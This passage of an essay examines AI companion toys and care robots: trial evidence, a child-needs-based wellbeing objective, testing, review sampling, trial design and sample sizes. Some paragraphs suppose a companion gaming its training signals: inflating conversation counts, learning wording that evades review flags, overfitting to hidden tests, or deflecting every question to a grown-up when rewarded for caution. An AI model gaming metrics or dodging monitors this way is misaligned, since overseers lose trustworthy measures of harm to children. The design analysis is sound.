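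The most useful trial among older people, which Khan and Blagrove single out for using a switched-off robot as a control, was run in Australia by Wendy Moyle and colleagues. They gave 415 care-home residents with dementia either a robotic seal called Paro, the same seal with its electronics switched off, or their usual care. Those with a seal had it for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. In the 2017 results, residents looked at and talked to the working seal more than the switched-off one. The working seal also increased pleasure and reduced agitation compared with usual care, but it had no clear advantage over the switched-off seal on either measure, so much of the comfort may have come from having something soft to hold.

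Evidence on ElliQ, the tabletop companion, is weaker. New York State's Office for the Aging announced a "95% reduction in loneliness" among its users in 2023. There was no comparison group, and the figure seems to be the share of users who said the device helped.

Short studies are less of a problem for these products than for toys, because a person with advanced dementia needs comfort now, and ten weeks is long enough to see whether a robotic seal provides it. Finding out whether relatives start to visit less would take a longer study.

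### Weeks of evidence and years of harm

| Study | Participants | Exposure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Cambridge | 14 children, 3 to 5 | Filmed play at a children's centre | None |
| Dangol and colleagues | 8 children, 6 to 11 | Two sessions of 45 minutes | None |
| *ELLA* | 10 children, 4 to 6 | 8 days, 1.4 hours in total | None |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | 3 weeks, about 3.5 hours in total | Word games |
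| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks | Other versions of the chatbot |
| Moyle's trial of Paro | 415 people with dementia | 10 weeks, up to 7.5 hours in total | Switched-off seal, usual care |

Among the children adopted from Romania, lasting problems were much more common in those who had spent six months or more in an institution. A baby awake for ten hours a day spends about 1,800 waking hours there in six months. A child who played with a toy for an hour a day would take five years to reach 1,800 hours, and would have parents to care for them the rest of the time. The children in *ELLA* averaged less than a thousandth of those hours.

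Short studies are good at finding immediate faults, such as a toy ignoring a sad child, and can test whether a child has learned a word, but they are bad at detecting slow changes in how a child gets on with people. A three-week study that found no measurable harm to adults is therefore weak reassurance about a three-year-old who keeps one of these toys until starting school.

A longer study may not need to follow children into adulthood, since much of the harm from institutions was already clear by age six. A child who got a talking toy at three in 2025 will turn six in 2028.

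## How to write and test a wellbeing objective for an AI caregiver

Suppose a company wants to sell an AI companion that will talk and play with a four-year-old for two hours a day. The company must decide what the companion is for, which parts of that to train it on, and how to find out whether the companion leaves the child better or worse off. The companion is invented, as are the numbers about it below unless a source is named.

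### Starting from what a child needs

The company will write a different objective if it starts from what a child needs rather than from what the companion can record, such as minutes, conversations and ratings. WHO's *Nurturing care for early childhood development* (2018), written with UNICEF and the World Bank, lists five needs: good health, adequate nutrition, security and safety, opportunities for early learning, and responsive caregiving. Responsive caregiving means noticing and responding to a child's movements, sounds, gestures and requests. The framework treats it as a need in its own right, on a level with health and nutrition.

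The five needs overlap. WHO wants adults to allow for social contact while feeding a child, and describes responsive caregiving as the basis for recognising illness. An adult who knows a child well will notice when the child is unusually quiet.

The framework focuses on the period from pregnancy to age three. *The next 1000 days* (Draper, Yousafzai and colleagues, 2024) applies it to children aged two to five in low- and middle-income countries. It reports that 86% of these children had a healthy weight, but fewer than a third had access to developmental stimulation. It also notes that a child's main caregivers do not fully explain how skills develop at this age, because children spend more time with other people. The company should therefore care about the child's contact with siblings, grandparents and friends as well as parents.

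WHO uses "caregivers" to mean parents, families and other people who look after children. We cannot tell from the framework whether a machine's replies count as responsive caregiving, and there is no good evidence yet that they do. A cautious objective would give the companion no credit for its own warmth and would require that it not reduce the care the child gets from people. This may undervalue a good product until a trial measures its effects.

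The wellbeing objective could then be that the child learns something from the companion, comes to no harm from it, and has at least as much responsive contact with other people as they would without it.

### What to require, what to improve and what to watch

| Need | How the company treats it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Good health | Floor | The companion alerts an adult if the child is hurt or ill |
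| Nutrition | Floor | It stays silent during meals |
| Security and safety | Floor | It gives no dangerous advice and never pressures the child to stay |
| Early learning | Target to optimise | The child can use a new word a week later |
| Responsive caregiving | Monitored, never rewarded | How much the child talks with people, and whom the child goes to when upset |

A floor suits safety because teaching a child twenty new words cannot make up for telling the child where the knives are. The company does not release a version that fails a floor, however well it teaches. A version that passes gets no extra reward for being more cautious, because such a reward could train the companion to answer every question with "ask a grown-up".

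Testing a floor for a rare danger takes many conversations. If testers hold 3,000 conversations and find no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, because the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 is too high, because a child who has five conversations a day has about 1,800 a year, and roughly one such child in six would get a dangerous answer within a year.

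Some floors are easier to check. MLex's *AI toys need regulation, new safety kitemarks, systemic impact study urges* (2026) reports that the Cambridge researchers want regulators to limit toys' ability to affirm friendship. A tester can find out in a minute whether a toy calls itself the child's best friend.

Learning is a reasonable thing to optimise. A researcher quoted in PBS News' *Helpful or harmful?* (2026) says children can learn information from technology by preschool age, and CHIA reports that AI toys could support language development. Someone other than the company should choose the words and test the child on them, because otherwise the companion could score well by teaching easy words. The company should also fix the two-hour limit in advance, so that optimisation can change what happens during those two hours but cannot extend them.

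The child's happiness is a worse target, though a more tempting one. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) includes imaginary cases that researchers presented to parents. In one, a child with an AI toy becomes happier and more talkative, but starts calling the toy a best friend and telling it things the parents have not heard. In another, a toy cheers up a child by joining in the mockery of a classmate. Training on smiles or talkativeness would reward both toys. The company should investigate when a child becomes unhappy, but should not reward the companion for making the child happier.

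### Ways of checking, and how they fail

Trained raters can watch a child play with a parent and score how the two respond to each other, without knowing whether the family has a companion. This is probably the best way to see relational care, but it is slow. Two raters would need about 590 hours in total just to watch two 20-minute recordings of each of 442 children. Parents may also be more attentive on camera, and the recordings show the inside of their homes. Filming at a children's centre can reduce both problems, but it shows raters less about ordinary evenings.

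The company can also keep some measures out of training and have an outside body use them as tests, telling the company only whether a version passed. But the company can still overfit to a test it never sees. If it submits 20 versions that are equally good for children and releases the one with the best score, that version will typically score about 1.9 standard errors above the average by chance alone. The outside body should therefore limit the number of attempts, change the test regularly and avoid publishing detailed scores.

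Time with people is the outcome closest to the main worry about these products. A small recorder in the child's clothing could count how often the child and another person take turns speaking. The companion already has a microphone, but using it would give the company recordings of family conversations and let the company produce the evidence about its own product. A separate device that is used two days a month and stores only counts would intrude less, though it would still pick up visitors who had not agreed to it.

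Counts of conversation between parent and child are easy to inflate. An AI companion rewarded for them could send the child to show a parent something every five minutes. The counts also don't distinguish a scolding from a bedtime story, so raters need to listen to a sample of the conversations, with the family's consent.

Human reviewers can notice problems that no test covers, but they can read only a small share of conversations. If 10,000 children use the companion for two hours a day, they produce 20,000 hours of conversation daily. A team that reviews one hour in every thousand reads 20 hours a day. A serious problem that occurs once per 1,000 hours would happen about 20 times a day, but the team would see it only about once every 50 days.

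Automatic flags can direct reviewers to the worst conversations, but they only detect problems somebody has thought of. Training the companion against the flags may also teach it to use wording that avoids them. The team should therefore also read some conversations at random. Review means a stranger reads what a four-year-old said in confidence. Parents should know this before they buy the companion, and the company needs a plan for what reviewers do if a child describes abuse.

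### An objective the companion treats as uncertain

A different approach is to follow the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should be uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask. Suppose the child wants another half-hour of play with the companion, within the daily limit. Playing on is worth 2 points if the child would otherwise be bored and alone, but −4 if a parent was about to read a story. Stopping is worth 0. Asking the parent loses half a point for the interruption, and the companion then does whatever the parent thinks best.

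| Chance that more play is good | Carry on | Stop | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2.8 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 70% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 95% | 1.7 | 0 | 1.4 |

The companion should ask whenever the chance is between 25% and 87.5%. At 70%, for example, asking has a much higher expected value than carrying on, which is what a companion that followed its best guess would do.

This works only if the parent's answer is a good guide to what the child needs. A tired parent may say yes every evening, and after hundreds of such answers the companion would become confident that more play is good and stop asking. Training could also teach it to ask when the parent is busy. The company could cap the companion's confidence at 85%, which in this example would keep it asking. The company could also compare the parents' answers with the raters' observations. But to judge when to ask, the companion has to learn the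 household's routines, which would further reduce the family's privacy.

### Designing the trial

None of these checks can show what the child would have been like without the companion. For that, the company needs a randomized trial, preferably run by researchers it does not control.

The researchers recruit families who already plan to buy a companion for a four-year-old. A computer assigns half of them to receive the companion and the other half to receive a voucher of the same value for anything except an AI toy. The voucher group continues with ordinary care, which may include nursery, grandparents and a lot of television. Siblings go into the same group, as they did in the Bucharest trial.

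The ethics differ from those of the Bucharest trial, because this trial gives families something that may do harm. It is defensible if nobody knows whether the companion is harmful, if the families would have bought it anyway, and if they can return it at any time.

Some families in the comparison group will buy an AI toy anyway. The main analysis should still count them in their original group, as in Bucharest. If a quarter of the comparison families buy one, the measured difference shrinks by about a quarter, and the trial needs 78% more children to detect it.

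The early measures should match the suspected harm. In this case, the child may talk less with people or take worries to the companion instead of a parent. After three months, researchers could count conversations at home. They could also give the child a toy tower that always collapses, with the parent and the companion both in the room, and record which one the child turns to. Teachers could rate attention at ages five and six, when problems are easier to detect.

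Suitable tests may not exist yet. Draper and colleagues call for measures of social skills and play at this age that researchers can use at scale and in everyday settings. Part of the trial's budget would have to go into developing them.

Follow-up should continue at least until the child has settled into school, and longer if the family agrees. Sixty years after the Zurich survey, Lannen and colleagues found 358 of the original 431 participants, but only 127 took part in the new assessment. A new trial can ask parents at the start for permission to contact them again, and ask the children themselves when they are old enough. Persistence also helps. In Zurich, a last letter to 65 people who had not responded brought in 14 of them.

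The researchers should write the stopping rule before the first child gets a companion. If they test the data five times and stop at the first result below the usual 5% cut-off, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. An independent board could instead check the data once, halfway through. It might stop the trial for benefit only if the difference is at least 2.8 standard errors, but stop it for harm if the difference is at least 2. The lower threshold for harm makes false alarms more likely, but missing real harm to children is worse than losing the company some sales. If the board stops the trial, the families return the companions but the researchers keep following both groups.

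### How many children the trial needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level. They accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For two equal groups, the normal approximation is:

children per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the effect size, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For an effect of 0.67, this gives 15.7 ÷ 0.45, or about 35 children. For deaths, the number that matters is how many people die, not how many take part:

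deaths in both groups = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (natural logarithm of the hazard ratio)²

The next table applies these formulas to four results from research on institutions. A four-year-old is awake for about twelve hours a day, so the last column is based on the assumption that two hours a day with a companion does a sixth as much harm as living in an institution.

| Outcome | Source | Effect | Needed for the full effect | Needed for a sixth of it |
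|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant DQ | Sand and colleagues | 1.60 | 7 per group | 221 per group |
| Cognition at about 60 | Sand and colleagues | 0.67 | 35 per group | 1,259 per group |
| Socioemotional development | Van IJzendoorn and colleagues | 0.32 | 154 per group | 5,519 per group |
| Death by age 65 | Lannen and colleagues | Hazard ratio 1.48 | About 204 deaths | About 7,350 deaths |

The approximation slightly underestimates the number of children needed when groups are very small, and a more exact calculation gives 8 instead of 7. The one-sixth figure is only meant to illustrate how quickly that number grows, since an effect one-sixth the size requires 36 times as many children. The true figure may be much smaller, or zero, for a child with attentive parents.

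Deaths are an impractical measure for this trial. About 13% of the people in the Zurich study had died by the end of follow-up. At that rate, researchers would have to follow about 1,600 people to the age of 65 to record 204 deaths. With only 107 deaths, the Zurich study had about a 53% chance of detecting a true hazard ratio of 1.48.

A more sensitive early measure can save far more money than efficient recruiting. An effect of 1.60 is five times as large as one of 0.32, so detecting it takes about a twenty-fifth as many children. Observing 442 children may therefore cost less and be more informative than giving a questionnaire to 11,000 families, even though each observation is expensive.

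Measuring each child more than once also helps. If half the variation between children's scores is day-to-day noise, the trial needs twice as many children as it would with a perfect measure. Averaging each child's scores from two days reduces this to one and a half times as many.

But the measure with the largest effect in the table is not necessarily the right one for the trial. The infant DQ was sensitive to the lack of company in Zurich, but it may barely change when a toy takes some of a four-year-old's time with a parent. Minutes of conversation with people should change quickly, but they are less informative about the child's life at 20. Researchers should include both kinds of measure and name the main one before the trial starts.

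### Why finding nothing may mean little

Suppose the company tests its companion on 35 children and compares them with 35 others using a general behaviour questionnaire. If the companion causes harm of 0.32 standard deviations, the trial has about a 27% chance of detecting it, so the company would probably be able to report truthfully that it had found no statistically significant harm.

If the two groups had the same average, the confidence interval would run from about −0.47 to 0.47, so the result would be compatible with harm larger than the average gap between children in institutions and children in families on such measures.

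A better rule is to decide beforehand how much harm would be unacceptable, and to require results that rule out that much harm. Suppose the standard deviation of children's daily conversation with people is 60 minutes, and the researchers set the limit at a loss of 15 minutes, or 0.25 standard deviations. If the companion makes no difference, a trial with 252 children per group would have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss that large. This rule also improves the company's incentives. A small, careless trial helps the company if a product passes whenever nobody detects harm, but it fails if the company has to rule harm out.

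### Products that change every month

The most practical objection is that a company may update its companion a dozen times during a one-year trial, so the results will apply to a version it no longer sells.

Online platforms have a similar problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from platforms and universities. The platforms care about results over a quarter or a year, but their typical experiments last between three days and three months.

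One solution is a surrogate index, which combines several early measures into a prediction of the later outcome. Researchers fit the prediction formula to older records that contain both the early measures and the later outcome. They then run a short experiment, apply the formula to everyone in it, and compare the average predictions for the groups with and without the treatment. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) used this method on a job training programme in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the nine-year data itself.

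*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) gives the method's two assumptions. First, the early measures must capture everything about the treatment that matters for the later outcome, much as in Prentice's criterion. Second, the link between the early measures and the later outcome must be the same in the new experiment as in the old records.

The method can work well over short periods. *PROXIMA* (2026) cites a check of 200 Netflix experiments, where predictions from 14 days of data were 95% consistent with results at 63 days. Precision for launch decisions was lower, at 79%, so about a fifth of the launches that looked justified at 14 days did not at 63 days.

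A companion for children is a much harder case. Nobody has records of children who grew up with one, so the company would have to fit its index to children who did not, and that index could not be trusted to predict the companion's effect. The companion also stays in the child's bedroom after the early measurements, and Sigerson and colleagues point out that a lasting change of this kind violates the usual assumptions. Even a good index would predict only the outcome recorded in its data. A World Bank blog post complains that studies of early childhood programmes often report a gain of 0.2 standard deviations in test scores, when people want to know whether the children will be less likely to be poor as adults.

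The workshop's participants thought that effects rarely change direction over time, but that changes to content quality were one exception. Facebook turned off some of its quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. The participants also described how a company can make an early measure misleading by trying to raise it. If people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a company can send everyone a notification every seven days, which raises activity on day 7 without creating lasting interest.

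Staged release is more promising. The company first gives each update to a small group of families, while an equal number keep the old version, and releases the update more widely only if the results are acceptable.

| Families given the update | Problem with a 95% chance of occurring at least once | Smallest average effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | One that affects 3% of families | 0.40 |
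| 1,000 | One that affects 0.3% | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | One that affects 0.03% | 0.04 |

The early stages are good at catching obvious faults, provided somebody notices them, but worse at catching gradual change. For example, twelve monthly updates might each reduce the child's conversation with people by two minutes a day, for a total loss of 24 minutes a day. With the same standard deviation of 60 minutes, each update's effect is only 0.03 standard deviations, which is too small to detect reliably even with 10,000 families.

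The company should therefore also keep a comparison group that never gets the companion. The long trial compares this group with children who get the companion and all its updates, while the short tests compare each update with the version before it. Sigerson and colleagues note that a long experiment like this measures a sequence of versions, so it is hard to say which one caused an effect. This is acceptable for measuring a child's wellbeing, because children who own the companion go through the same sequence. The trial also stays relevant for years, because the updates do not change the basic arrangement, in which a machine talks to a young child for two hours a day.

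Small toy makers could not afford all this testing alone, but several that use the same underlying model could share a long trial and each test only their own characters and filters. Regulators could also encourage this testing. The University of Cambridge reports that its researchers want safety kitemarks for AI toys, and a kitemark could depend on how many stages a product has passed. According to MLex, the researchers also want model developers to supply only toy makers that follow their recommendations, so a company that skipped the tests could lose access to the model its toy runs on.
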